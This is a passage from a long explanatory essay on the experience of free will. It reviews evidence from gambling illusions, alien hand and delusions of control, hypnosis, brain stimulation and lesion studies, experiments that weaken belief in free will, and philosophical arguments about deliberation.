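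People can also exaggerate a skill they do have. Poker players who overrate themselves still influence their results, so they are wrong only about how much. Some slot machines have a button that lets players stop the reels, but pressing it doesn't affect the result, which the machine has already determined when the reels start to spin. Clark and Wohl write that many gamblers who win after pressing the button have a compelling experience of having caused the win themselves. This experience is close to the sense of agency, and a comparator could help to produce it, since the player presses the button, expects the reels to stop and sees them stop. She then mistakenly extends her sense of control from stopping the reels to winning.

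### An error about the outcome and an error about the choice

Suppose one of Langer's office workers took the card with her favourite player and wrongly thought that this improved her chances. She could still have taken another card if she had wanted to, and nobody had steered her towards that one. Her feeling that several cards were available and that the choice was up to her may therefore have been accurate in the sense that compatibilists care about. A libertarian could also agree that she was wrong about her chances and still hold that her choice was free.

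Δp can't show whether someone is mistaken in thinking a choice was open. A working light switch has a Δp of 1 and a broken one has a Δp of 0, whether or not human choices are determined. The measure compares rounds in which someone pressed a button with rounds in which she didn't. To find out whether she could have left the button alone in a round when she pressed it, researchers would have to rerun that same round with everything else exactly the same. So even if every experiment on the illusion of control had succeeded, people's feeling that their choices are open could still be accurate.

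The two kinds of error overlap when people think of an option in terms of its result. Clark and Wohl describe patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can make such patients very anxious. Those who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas felt less anxious and had fewer symptoms of panic, although the dial did nothing. They could turn the dial, but they wrongly believed that this would reduce the gas. Like the driver who hasn't heard that the ring road is closed, they thought they had an option that they didn't have, because they were wrong about what their actions would lead to.

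If students kept their tickets because they would regret a bad swap and blame themselves for it, they presumably felt that swapping was up to them. Their refusal to swap may then be better evidence of that feeling than of a mistake about the odds.

Researchers could also borrow a method from the box experiments. Klusowski and colleagues found the source of the apparent illusion only because they questioned some participants before the choice. In the 2013 surveys on determinism, participants rated how open their choice felt and then learned about causal completeness. If a randomly chosen half had given that rating only after the lesson, the researchers could have seen whether the lesson changed how open people remembered their choice feeling.

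A person who presses the button in nearly every round rarely sees what happens when she doesn't, so she has little evidence that could correct her. Someone who feels that she could have chosen differently in exactly the same conditions has even less, because she never sees those conditions twice. Choosing differently next time wouldn't test the feeling, because she would then have the new motive that Hume described. If the feeling were mistaken, a lifetime of choosing would give her no chance to notice, so the fact that experience has never contradicted it is little reason to trust it.

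## What happens when the feeling is missing or is produced by brain stimulation?

A gambler who blows on his dice feels control he doesn't have. Some people have the reverse problem. Their bodies make purposeful movements that they don't feel they are making. Surgeons have stimulated the brains of awake patients and made them want to move, or even believe they had moved, while they lay still. If a single brain process produced the whole feeling of free will, the parts of that feeling should appear and disappear together, but in these cases they often don't.

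### Anarchic hands and delusions of control

In 1989, Banks and colleagues described a man who was playing checkers when his left hand made a move he didn't want. He corrected it with his right hand, and the left hand made the same move again. At other times he tried to open a closet with one hand while the other closed it. Another patient's left hand groped for nearby objects and grasped her throat while she slept, so she went to bed with the arm tied. She spoke of the hand as if it were independent, but never denied that it was hers.

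Neurologists call this an anarchic hand, or more loosely an alien hand or limb. *Alien limb syndrome* links it mainly to damage in the middle of the frontal lobes and in the front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The movements are well aimed and fit the objects around them. Patients still feel that the hand belongs to them, but they have lost the sense of agency over its movements. Their experience seems largely accurate, since the man hadn't intended the move on the checkerboard and couldn't prevent it.

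In *Alien Hand Syndrome*, Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010) scanned one patient while the affected hand moved by itself and while the patient moved it on purpose. Both kinds of movement activated similar areas, including the primary motor cortex. Only the unwanted movements also activated part of the right frontal lobe, the inferior frontal gyrus. That activity might have helped cause the unwanted movements or been a response to them, and a single case can't show which. Other cases may not be comparable because, according to *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena*, neurologists use one name for three conditions. In one, the limb floats upwards or writhes. In another, patients lose the sense of agency or stop recognizing one side of the body as theirs. Only the third involves complex, purposeful movements like those of the checkers player.

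Some people with schizophrenia have delusions of control, in which the movement itself is normal. Someone reaches for a comb, picks it up and uses it, but says an outside force moved their arm. Unlike the checkers player, this person seems to have done what they meant to do, so the missing sense of agency is a mistake. According to the comparator model, the cause is a faulty prediction, which would make the person's own movement feel unexpected.

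Temporal binding doesn't offer much support for that explanation. *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* (Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Patrick Haggard and others in which people with schizophrenia perceived a shorter interval between their actions and the effects than healthy people did. If a shorter interval meant a stronger feeling of agency, these patients would feel more agency than healthy people. However, the result varies with patients' symptoms, and binding is a doubtful measure of agency in healthy people too.

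### When a person cannot will a movement

People with functional movement disorders have tremors, jerks or weakness that damage to the nervous system does not explain. A functional tremor often fades or changes rhythm when the patient is distracted, much as deliberate shaking would. But patients say the tremor is involuntary, and doctors no longer assume they are pretending. Mark Hallett, who helped develop the probe method, classes these conditions as disorders of volition, along with alien hand and delusions of control.

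Functional paralysis affects the feeling that options are open as well as the sense of agency. *Mark Hallett and the renaissance of functional neurological disorder* quotes Benjamin Brodie, who wrote in 1837 that the muscles of such patients could obey the will, but "the function of volition is not exercised". In 1873, Paget wrote that these patients say "I cannot", which looks to others like "I will not", but the truth is "I cannot will".

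If Paget was right, these patients are a problem for Hume's definition of liberty as the power to act or not act as one wills. A woman with functional paralysis might well lift her leg if she willed it, so she has that power, but she can't will it. Yudkowsky's test has the same problem, because it treats an option as reachable if she would get there if she chose to. She feels that lifting her leg is not open to her, and she may be right even though nothing is wrong with the leg. So whether an option is open must depend on whether a person can choose it, as well as on what would happen if she did.

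### Hypnosis and table-turning

People with healthy brains can also lose the sense of agency. A hypnotist asks someone to hold out an arm, then repeatedly suggests that it is growing heavy and that a weight is pulling it down. Some people's arms sink, and many of these people say afterwards that the arm fell on its own.

When a hypnotist suggests that a person's arm will fall, the thought of it falling comes just before the movement and matches it, but the person doesn't feel that they willed it. This is an awkward case for Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation. Wegner can answer that the hypnotist provides a rival cause. The thought is also an expectation ("my arm will fall") rather than an intention ("I will lower my arm"). But if that difference matters, a matching thought isn't enough to produce the feeling of will, and the theory has to explain what makes a thought an intention.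 People's reports may also be unreliable, because the hypnotist has just told them that they can't resist, and they may be repeating what they heard.

In the mid-nineteenth century, table-turning became popular among spiritualists, who sat with their hands on a table and waited for spirits to move it. Sometimes it turned so fast that they could hardly keep up, and they were convinced that they weren't pushing. In 1853, the physicist Michael Faraday put force-measuring devices between the sitters' hands and the table and found that the hands were moving it. Ouija boards work in much the same way, with several people's fingers on a pointer that seems to spell out messages by itself.

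The sitters had lost the sense of causing the movement. Each of them could feel other people's hands moving the table, so it was hard to judge their own share, as it was for the students in the I Spy experiment. Someone who lowers an arm under hypnosis has no partner, which makes hypnosis the stronger example of a movement that looks voluntary but doesn't feel voluntary.

### Urges produced by an electrode

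Before operating on people with severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brain and stimulate one spot after another to find out what each does. *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (Fried, Katz and colleagues, 1991) describes this procedure in 13 patients, concentrating on the supplementary motor area. The researchers stimulated 299 sites for up to five seconds each while the patients named pictures. They raised the current in steps of 0.5 or 1 milliamp, up to 10 milliamps, and usually stopped when the stimulation had an effect.

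Stimulation had an effect at 129 sites, most often a visible movement. At 15 sites, in four patients, it produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. At six sites, in three patients, people felt a movement that didn't occur. One said "I feel my arm is moving" while the arm lay still. About half of the urges came from one woman, and at some of her sites a slightly stronger current then produced a movement:

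| Weaker current | What she reported | Stronger current | What her body did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mA | An urge to move her right leg inward | 5 mA | Her right shoulder rotated inward |
| 4 mA | A "need to do something with right hand" | 5 mA | Her right arm straightened, as if to push something away |
| 5 mA | An urge to move her right thumb and index finger | 5.5 mA | Her right hand moved slightly, then her shoulder rotated |
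| 6 mA | A feeling that her right hand was about to move | 7 mA | Her right elbow bent |

*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* interprets the urge as the first part of a build-up of preparation that triggers the movement when it peaks. On this view, Wegner is wrong to treat the feeling as a late sign of a decision made elsewhere. The second row of the table fits this interpretation well, but the first doesn't, because the patient felt an urge in her leg and then moved her shoulder. Fried and colleagues say that such a change of limb was rare, but the movement was often closer to the trunk than the urge, and at some sites a stronger current never produced a movement. The urge and the movement may therefore come from neighbouring groups of neurons that respond to different currents.

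These urges are also much rarer than their fame suggests. *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 452 stimulations of the same general region in 38 patients, at currents from 0.5 to 7 mA. The doctors asked patients to describe anything they noticed. Only two stimulations produced an urge without a movement, and more than half produced nothing. Trevisi and colleagues think researchers have relied far too heavily on the 1991 result.

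They may be right, but differences in procedure could also have hidden urges. Their current pulses were five times as long as those Fried's team used, and their patients' limbs moved at about 2.3 mA on average, while most of the movements that Fried's team describes in detail needed 3.5 mA or more. A half-milliamp increase was therefore proportionally larger, and may have made some patients move without first producing an urge.

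### Wanting to move, and believing one has moved

People can feel an urge to move an arm, a bit like an urge to sneeze, without feeling that they have chosen anything. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, seem to have produced something closer to an intention. They stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery for brain tumours. According to the British Psychological Society, they stimulated the parietal cortex in three patients and the premotor cortex, which lies just in front of the primary motor cortex, in the other four.

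Stimulating the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong wish to move the opposite hand, arm or foot, and stimulating the left gave them a wish to move their lips or talk. When the researchers increased the current, patients believed they had made these movements, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients' mouths or limbs move, but the patients denied having moved.

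National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* presents the experiment as a challenge to Descartes' idea that the mind exists outside the physical world. The experiment shows that electrical activity in the brain can produce a wish to move, but Descartes believed that the body affects the mind, as when an injury causes pain. The article's title also overstates the result, because the patients described, unprompted and in their own words, a wish to move a hand, which is different from feeling able either to move it or to keep it still.

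The experiment is a better illustration of Spinoza's point about the stone. A surgeon's electrode caused the wish, and the patients experienced it as their own. Evidently a wish can feel like a person's own without coming from their reasons. But this doesn't show that people's everyday wishes come from anything other than their own reasons.

The evidence about the parietal cortex comes from only three people, all with brain tumours. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* points out that one patient's tumour was close to the stimulated site and might have changed how that part of the brain was organized. The same paper reports that magnetic pulses over the parietal cortex of healthy people produced no sensation of movement. But the two results don't really conflict, because most of the sites stimulated during surgery in the 2009 study were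 further to the side, and the surgical stimulation lasted four seconds instead of half a second.

### Saying "OK" with a hand that has stopped

The patients in 2009 may not have noticed the movements caused by premotor stimulation because they had never intended to move. In the comparator model, a movement caused by an electrode may involve no copy of a command, and so no prediction to compare with the feedback. For *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (2020), Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues therefore stimulated the brain while people were moving on purpose.

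Twelve patients, awake during surgery for slow-growing tumours, repeatedly gripped and turned a small handle they couldn't see. Eight said "OK" after each turn, or "STOP" if they had any difficulty. The researchers then applied a current of 2 to 4.5 mA to either the premotor cortex or the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives sensations from the hand. At the sites relevant here, stimulating either area stopped the hand completely.

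With somatosensory stimulation, patients said "STOP" in all ten trials in which the hand stopped. With premotor stimulation, they kept saying "OK" in eight of the nine trials in which they could still speak clearly. The other four patients instead answered a question after the premotor stimulation, and in all four trials they said they had done the task correctly.

| Stimulation | Patients | What the body did | What patients reported |
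|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary motor area (1991) | 4 of 13 | Usually nothing | An urge to move, or a coming movement |
| Parietal cortex, weaker current (2009) | 3 | Nothing | Wanting to move |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current (2009) | 3 | Nothing | Having moved |
| Premotor cortex at rest (2009) | 4 | Moved | Not having moved |
| Premotor cortex during a task (2020) | 8 | Stopped moving | Still moving |
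| Somatosensory cortex during a task (2020) | 4 | Stopped moving | Having stopped |

Fornia and colleagues compare the premotor result to a condition that can follow a stroke, in which people with a paralysed arm insist that they are moving it. They think the premotor cortex normally detects the mismatch between the intended movement and the lack of one, and that when it can't, people believe they made the movement they intended. The parietal cortex seems to play a different role. In *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements* (Desmurget, Richard and colleagues, 2018), stimulation further back in the parietal cortex also stopped voluntary hand movements, but Fornia and colleagues report that all the patients knew they couldn't move.

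A patient who has been saying "OK" in rhythm might just keep saying it, and premotor stimulation could make it harder to switch to "STOP" without affecting what the person feels. The four patients who answered afterwards help to rule this out, but they were asked "Did you correctly execute the motor task?", which invites a yes. All four had, however, answered no when a researcher jammed the handle before the stimulation began. The evidence would be more convincing if the researchers had also jammed the handle at unpredictable moments during the experiment and asked the somatosensory patients the same question afterwards.

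### Networks for wanting and owning

Damage to quite different places in the brain can produce the same loss. In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will* (2018), Darby, Joutsa and colleagues looked for what these places have in common. They collected 50 published cases of alien limb and 28 cases in which people hardly moved or spoke because they had lost the drive to, a condition called akinetic mutism when severe. They traced each injury onto a standard brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find other regions whose activity normally rises and falls with that of the injured spot.

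All 28 injuries that took away the drive to act were in places connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Of the 50 alien limb injuries, 45 were in places connected to the precuneus. Of 16 sites from earlier studies where stimulation had changed people's experience of volition or agency, 15 belonged to a common network that closely matched the two lesion networks combined.

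If this is right, wanting to act and feeling responsible for an action depend on different brain networks. But *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method produces very similar maps for conditions as different as addiction and epilepsy. According to The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, the analysis suggests that the map for any condition would eventually converge on nearly the same network. Other researchers still rely on the method and have used it to choose targets in clinical trials for anxiety and depression.

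Two maps made by this method might resemble each other whatever data went into them. Darby's team can partly answer this objection, because its maps for the two conditions had different centres, and both results held up when the team compared them with injuries that cause paralysis or involuntary movements without the same change in experience. The objection does make the match with the stimulation sites less convincing.

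Darby and colleagues compared alien limb with hemichorea, in which people make involuntary movements but still feel responsible for them. They treated hemichorea as the condition in which agency is intact, but they note a further difficulty. If neither group intends the movements, the people with alien limb are right to disown them, and the people with hemichorea may be the ones whose sense of agency is wrong.

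### Knowing one is in control without feeling it

In depersonalisation, people feel detached from themselves and their bodies, and often describe acting like an automaton or on autopilot. Ciaunica and colleagues quote one person who said, "I 'know' I'm in control, but I'm not 'feeling' in control." The person moves normally and, unlike someone with a delusion of control, doesn't attribute their movements to an outside force. They judge correctly that they are acting, but the usual feeling is missing. Dennett and Carruthers think experiences of agency are just judgements about oneself, which makes this case hard to explain. They could reply that the person is making a second judgement, that something seems wrong, but they would still have to explain what prompts that judgement.

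About 1–2% of people have the condition, and almost half of college students say they have had such experiences. Ciaunica and colleagues compared 46 people who often had them with 47 who seldom did. In an online task, participants pressed the space bar when a dot turned green and heard a tone 100 to 900 ms later. They estimated the delay and rated their sense of agency on a nine-point scale. The researchers measured binding by comparing these estimates with estimates of the delay between two tones.

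The researchers expected lower ratings and weaker binding in people who often felt depersonalised, but found no significant overall difference in either. They suggest that the two measures are not linked in these people, because ratings and binding were related across the whole sample (a correlation of 0.23) but not in this group. The data don't show this, because the correlation was 0.15 in this group and 0.25 in the other, neither was significant, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

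The study does not show that depersonalisation leaves agency unchanged either. None of the participants was a patient, and the questionnaire covered the previous six months, so people who often felt like automata may have felt normal while pressing the space bar. The groups also differed in sex and age. One had 41 women among its 46 people, while the other had 22 among its 47 and was about seven years older on average. To find out what happens to agency during depersonalisation, researchers would have to test people while they feel it.

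### One source or several?

The urge to act, the sense of having acted and the act itself can evidently occur separately. Stimulating the brain with an electrode can produce a wish to move without a movement, or a movement without any sense of making it. Someone with a delusion of control can carry out an intention and still feel that the act was not their own. These cases are hard to explain if the experience of acting is a single feeling produced by one event in the brain.

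Parts of the experience can fail separately without having independent sources, just as a car's lights and radio can fail separately although both run on the same battery. In the parietal patients, stimulation produced a wish to move, and a stronger current at the same sites produced a belief that they had moved. This looks more like two stages of one process than two unrelated processes. Damaged brains may also have reorganized, and the crucial reports in the stimulation studies come from a few people who were undergoing or awaiting surgery.

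The evidence is weaker still on whether stimulated patients felt they could have held back, because the published reports record only that they wanted to move. A surgeon could test this without extra surgery by sometimes only pretending to stimulate and asking the patient the same neutral question each time. If patients said they wanted to move but felt free not to, the stimulation would have produced an urge that left their options feeling open. If they said they had to move, it would have produced something more like a compulsion, which would be a poor model of an ordinary choice.

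## Does disbelief in free will change the feeling?

A surgeon can make a patient want to move by passing a current through the brain, but it is less clear whether an argument can change how choosing feels. Someone who measures the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and finds them equal still sees one as longer. But someone who thinks a shop closes at six and then reads that it closes at five changes their mind. If the feeling of free will is like the visual illusion, people who come to accept determinism should still feel that their options are open. If it is a judgement about oneself, as Dennett and Carruthers think, it should weaken as their belief in free will does.

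The comparison isn't a perfect test, because some judgements also persist despite contrary evidence. A nervous flyer can know the accident statistics and still half expect the plane to crash. To use the test, researchers would have to weaken people's belief in free will and then ask them how choosing feels. Many have tried to weaken the belief, but they have nearly always measured something else afterwards.

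### Texts against free will

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler introduced the usual method in 2008. Some participants read a passage by Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, arguing that free will is an illusion. Others read a passage from the same book that did not mention free will. According to Rigoni's doctoral thesis, both groups then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. People who had read the argument against free will pressed the bar less often. In a second experiment, people who had pondered statements against free will paid themselves suspiciously large rewards. Vohs and Schooler warned that disbelief might provide "the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes".

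Other teams struggled to repeat this. In 2015, Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla reported no effect on cheating when they repeated the first experiment for the Open Science Collaboration, a project that repeated a hundred published psychology studies. To test whether Crick's argument might have been too hard to follow, or the questionnaire about free will too unreliable, researchers had 621 people take part in either a close repeat or a version with an easier text and a better questionnaire, but the improvements made no difference.

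*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco, Schooler and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives the average differences, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), between people who received a message against free will and people who didn't.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average difference | After correction for small-study bias |
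|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | 0.29 weaker | 0.31 to 0.33 weaker |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 stronger | 0.06 to 0.13 stronger |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 more | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 more (not significant) | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 more (not significant) | 0 |
| Punishing others | 9 | 0.15 less (not significant) | 0 |

The messages slightly shifted what people said they believed. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.29 means that about 61% of the comparison group believed in free will more strongly than the average person who received a message against it. Some comparison groups had received a message in favour of free will. When the comparison was with a neutral message, the difference was only 0.18.

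The effects on behaviour are much less secure because they came mostly from small experiments, a pattern that often arises when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. When the researchers estimated what a study with no sampling error would find, the effects disappeared. For example, where a message had measurably changed people's beliefs, the average effect on cheating was very large, at 0.94, but three of the four results behind that figure came from Vohs and Schooler's own article.

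This doesn't show that belief in free will has no influence on behaviour, and Genschow and colleagues conclude only that the evidence for an effect is insufficient. A real effect could be hard to detect. Suppose that people whose belief is one standard deviation weaker cheat 0.3 standard deviations more (an invented figure). A message that weakens belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then increase cheating by about 0.09 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

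The messages also weakened belief in dualism (the idea that the mind or soul is separate from the body) by 0.29 and slightly strengthened belief in fate. So even if the effect on behaviour were reliable, it might have come from people thinking that effort is pointless, which does not follow from determinism.

It is also doubtful whether people really changed their minds. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (Genschow, Protzko and Braem, 2026) reports three experiments on how long the change lasts. People who had read an argument against free will still reported weaker belief the next day and, in one experiment, a week later. But the lasting effect disappeared in the third experiment, where the researchers kept participants from connecting the later questionnaire with the text. Some people may therefore have given the answers they thought the researchers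 wanted. If reading a text doesn't change someone's belief in free will, the experiment can't show whether losing that belief would change the feeling of having free will.

Among the published experiments in the meta-analysis, two by Seto and Hicks came closest to measuring the feeling of having free will. People who had encountered arguments against free will reported feeling more alienated from themselves and less authentic. However, someone can feel inauthentic and still feel that every option is open.

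### The readiness potential and temporal binding

A few researchers have looked for changes in how people prepare or experience an action. *Inducing Disbelief in Free Will Alters Brain Correlates of Preconscious Motor Preparation* (Rigoni and colleagues, 2011) reported a smaller readiness potential in people who had read Crick's argument against free will. In the version of the experiment in Rigoni's thesis, 30 people read one of the two passages and then performed Libet's task. Afterwards, those who had read Crick's argument expressed less belief in their own free will, but not significantly less in other people's.

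The averaged brain signal was weaker in the group that doubted free will between 1,300 and 600 ms before they pressed the button. The researchers chose 1,300 ms because the groups first differed significantly there, which makes the test partly circular. A test covering more than two seconds before the press also found a difference, so the result does not depend entirely on this choice. The researchers think that people who doubt free will put less intentional effort into acting. But if the early part of the readiness potential is largely averaged noise, as the accumulator model implies, a smaller signal need not mean less effort.

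Reading the argument did not significantly change when people felt they intended to move, the measure closest to a report of experience. Those who had read it placed their intention 223 ms before the press, and the others 242 ms. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues (2014) tested whether disbelief in free will weakens the sense of agency in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*. Fifty-one students made two visits a week apart, reading Crick's argument against free will on one and a neutral passage on the other. On both visits they pressed a key, heard a tone 250 ms later and reported when one or the other had occurred. Temporal binding, the apparent shrinking of that interval, averaged 100 ms after the neutral passage and 77 ms after Crick's.

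The difference was just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.048), but would not have been in the usual two-sided test. Eleven students believed in free will *more* strongly after reading Crick. When the researchers excluded them, binding fell further, from 107 to 71 ms. We would expect this if belief were responsible, but the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. Binding is also a doubtful measure of agency.

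The students also did a task in which pressing a key made a coloured square appear, sometimes after a delay or in an unexpected colour. They rated how sure they were that they, and not the computer, had produced it. Reading Crick made no difference to these ratings. But Crick's argument gave them no reason to answer differently, because a person who thinks that her brain determined her keypress can still be certain that the keypress, and not the computer, produced the square. The ratings therefore don't show that the sense of agency survives disbelief, as a visual illusion would. To learn whether the feeling of free will had changed, the researchers would have had to ask the students whether they felt they could have pressed the other key.

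Neither result has much support from replication. The meta-analysis lists published experiments up to 2019. Rigoni's is the only one on the readiness potential, and none concerns binding, though the list would leave out failed attempts of this kind. Lynn and colleagues cite an earlier study that found stronger binding in people who already believed strongly in free will, but this correlation doesn't show that the belief caused the stronger binding. Rigoni and others also reported in 2013 that reading Crick made people slow down less after a mistake. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* describes a failed attempt to repeat this with the same task. The text shifted beliefs about as much as before, but people slowed down just as much whichever passage they had read.

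### Looking for the feeling

The writer Sam Harris, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and teaches meditation, thinks people can lose the feeling by paying attention to it. In *Free Will* (2012), he calls free will an illusion and adds that "the illusion of free will is itself an illusion", meaning that we don't really experience the freedom we think we do. One morning he drank coffee instead of tea and could not say why he had wanted coffee, because the wish had just appeared. Harris thinks anyone who watches closely will find that all thoughts and intentions appear this way.

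If he is right, the feeling resembles our impression that we see everything in front of us sharply. That impression fades, without any argument against it, when we try to read a word at the edge of our vision.

Harris's observation challenges the feeling of being the source of a choice more than the feeling of having options. Someone who notices that a wish for coffee came from nowhere may well feel less like the source of the choice, but she can still feel that tea is available. Watching for a wish may also change the experience. A person who waits for one to appear has stopped comparing options, much like the participants in the mock brain scanner who expected a machine to supply their numbers. Harris may be accurately describing what it is like to wait for a choice rather than to make one.

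People who have practised this kind of attention for years should be good at reporting their intentions. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019) reviews experiments using Libet's task in which experienced mindfulness meditators reported earlier W times than non-meditators. People who respond easily to hypnosis reported the latest times, on average after they had moved. Lush and Dienes explain both results by how well people can detect their own intentions. They think meditators practise noticing intentions, while hypnosis works best on people who can act on an intention without being aware of it.

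Those results do not decide whether Harris is right. Meditators reported an intention earlier than other people did, so they evidently found one when they looked. But Harris could say that an intention noticed early still simply appeared. W times also depend partly on inference, and meditators may expect to be good at noticing intentions. Comparing people who chose to meditate with people who didn't also can't show that meditation caused the difference. Lush and Dienes write that they were testing people before and after mindfulness training, but they were measuring responsiveness to hypnosis.

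*Illusory Temporal Binding in Meditators* (Lush, Parkinson and Dienes, 2016) reports that meditators also perceive the effect of an action as too close in time to the action, and by a wider margin than non-meditators do. This error is called temporal binding. The researchers suggest that meditators have more precise information about when they acted, so the brain relies more on the time of the action when it estimates the time of the effect. If binding did measure the sense of agency, close attention would seem to strengthen that sense, the opposite of what Harris would lead us to expect.

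Other writers on meditation expect it to give people more freedom. Lush and Dienes quote the philosopher Repetti, who thinks that meditators become more aware of what triggers their behaviour and so more able to refrain. On this view, a meditator who notices an urge to check her phone can let it pass. Harris and Repetti seem to disagree about whether meditators' choices feel open or up to them, but the studies that Lush and Dienes review did not include that question.

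### Can a determinist deliberate?

Argument and attention may not be able to remove the feeling entirely. Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a rational being can act only under the idea of its own freedom. When we are deciding what to do, we can't assume that causes outside our reasoning will settle the decision for us. Kant concluded that a rational being is free for practical purposes, whatever theory can prove about it.

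In 1986 the philosopher Tomis Kapitan described what a person must presume in order to deliberate. The driver choosing between the bridge and the ring road presumes that she would take either road if she chose it, and that nothing she already believes settles which one she will take. If Kapitan is right, the feeling that both routes are open should return whenever she starts to compare them, even after reading Crick, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion returns each time one looks at the lines.

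Some incompatibilists think deliberation requires more than not knowing what one will do. Peter van Inwagen argued that nobody can deliberate about an act without believing that it is possible for them to do it. He imagined someone in a room with two doors who believes that one of them is locked and impassable, but doesn't know which. She can wonder which door is unlocked, or decide which handle to try first, but she can't deliberate about which door to leave by, even though as far as she knows she might leave by either. So her uncertainty doesn't seem to be enough for deliberation. A determinist who believes that all her options but one are impossible seems to be in the same position, and to contradict herself whenever she deliberates.

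Derk Pereboom, who doubts that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame, replies that a determinist can deliberate without contradiction. He gives two conditions. In simplified form, they are:

1. She is not certain which option she will take, and nothing she is treating as settled rules any of them out.
2. She believes that, if she judged one option best as a result of deliberating, she would normally take it for that reason.

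The person in the room meets the first condition but not the second, because she might find the left-hand door locked even if she judged it best. The driver whose choice is determined meets both. She has not yet compared the traffic on the two routes, and she believes that the comparison will decide which way she turns. She can also believe, without contradiction, that earlier causes have already fixed its result.

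Pereboom's second condition explains van Inwagen's example without mentioning determinism, which is a strong point in its favour. His first condition is harder to apply to someone like the driver after five hundred evenings, who is practically certain she will take the bridge. Pereboom can say that she deliberates only if she stops treating this as settled, much as Deery says choosers set aside what they know about themselves.

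The reply concerns what a determinist must believe, which may differ from how choosing feels to her. She may believe only that she will do what she judges best, while the ring road still seems open to her in the stronger sense that Searle and Campbell described. She would then be like someone who sees one line as longer than another while knowing they are equal. She would not be contradicting herself, because she doesn't believe everything her experience suggests. So Pereboom could be right about deliberation even if determinists never lose the feeling.

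### Would losing it do harm?

In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), Saul Smilansky argues that libertarian free will does not exist, but that most people believe in it and that this is largely fortunate. He accepts that compatibilists are right to distinguish someone who steals freely from someone who steals at gunpoint. But he thinks that even the free thief is, at a deeper level, unlucky, because nobody ultimately chose to be the kind of person they are. Smilansky fears that if people fully accepted this, they would find it harder to take guilt seriously or be proud of their achievements. They might also try less hard if they expected to be able to say later that they could not have done otherwise. He thinks we should be wary of removing the illusion, but he doesn't propose deceiving the public, since most people already have it.

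Pereboom and others expect disbelief to do good, because people would stop punishing for revenge. Experiments once seemed to support both sides, with disbelievers cheating more but also punishing less. After correcting for small-study bias, Genschow and colleagues found no reliable effect on cheating or punishment. This removes what looked like Smilansky's best evidence. But his prediction concerns a society that has fully accepted that nobody is ultimately responsible. The experiments are a poor model of such a society, because they relied on an afternoon's reading that shifted questionnaire scores by a third of a standard deviation.

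Smilansky's argument also depends on whether the feeling of free will lasts without the belief. If it fades when people stop believing, they might lose the sense that it is up to them whether to cheat. If it returns whenever they deliberate, someone who has given up the belief will still feel, when she sees the answer on the screen, that she could press the space bar. Smilansky could reply that she may feel this and still excuse herself afterwards, because people make excuses according to what they believe. The danger would then come from losing the belief, and keeping the feeling might do little to prevent it.
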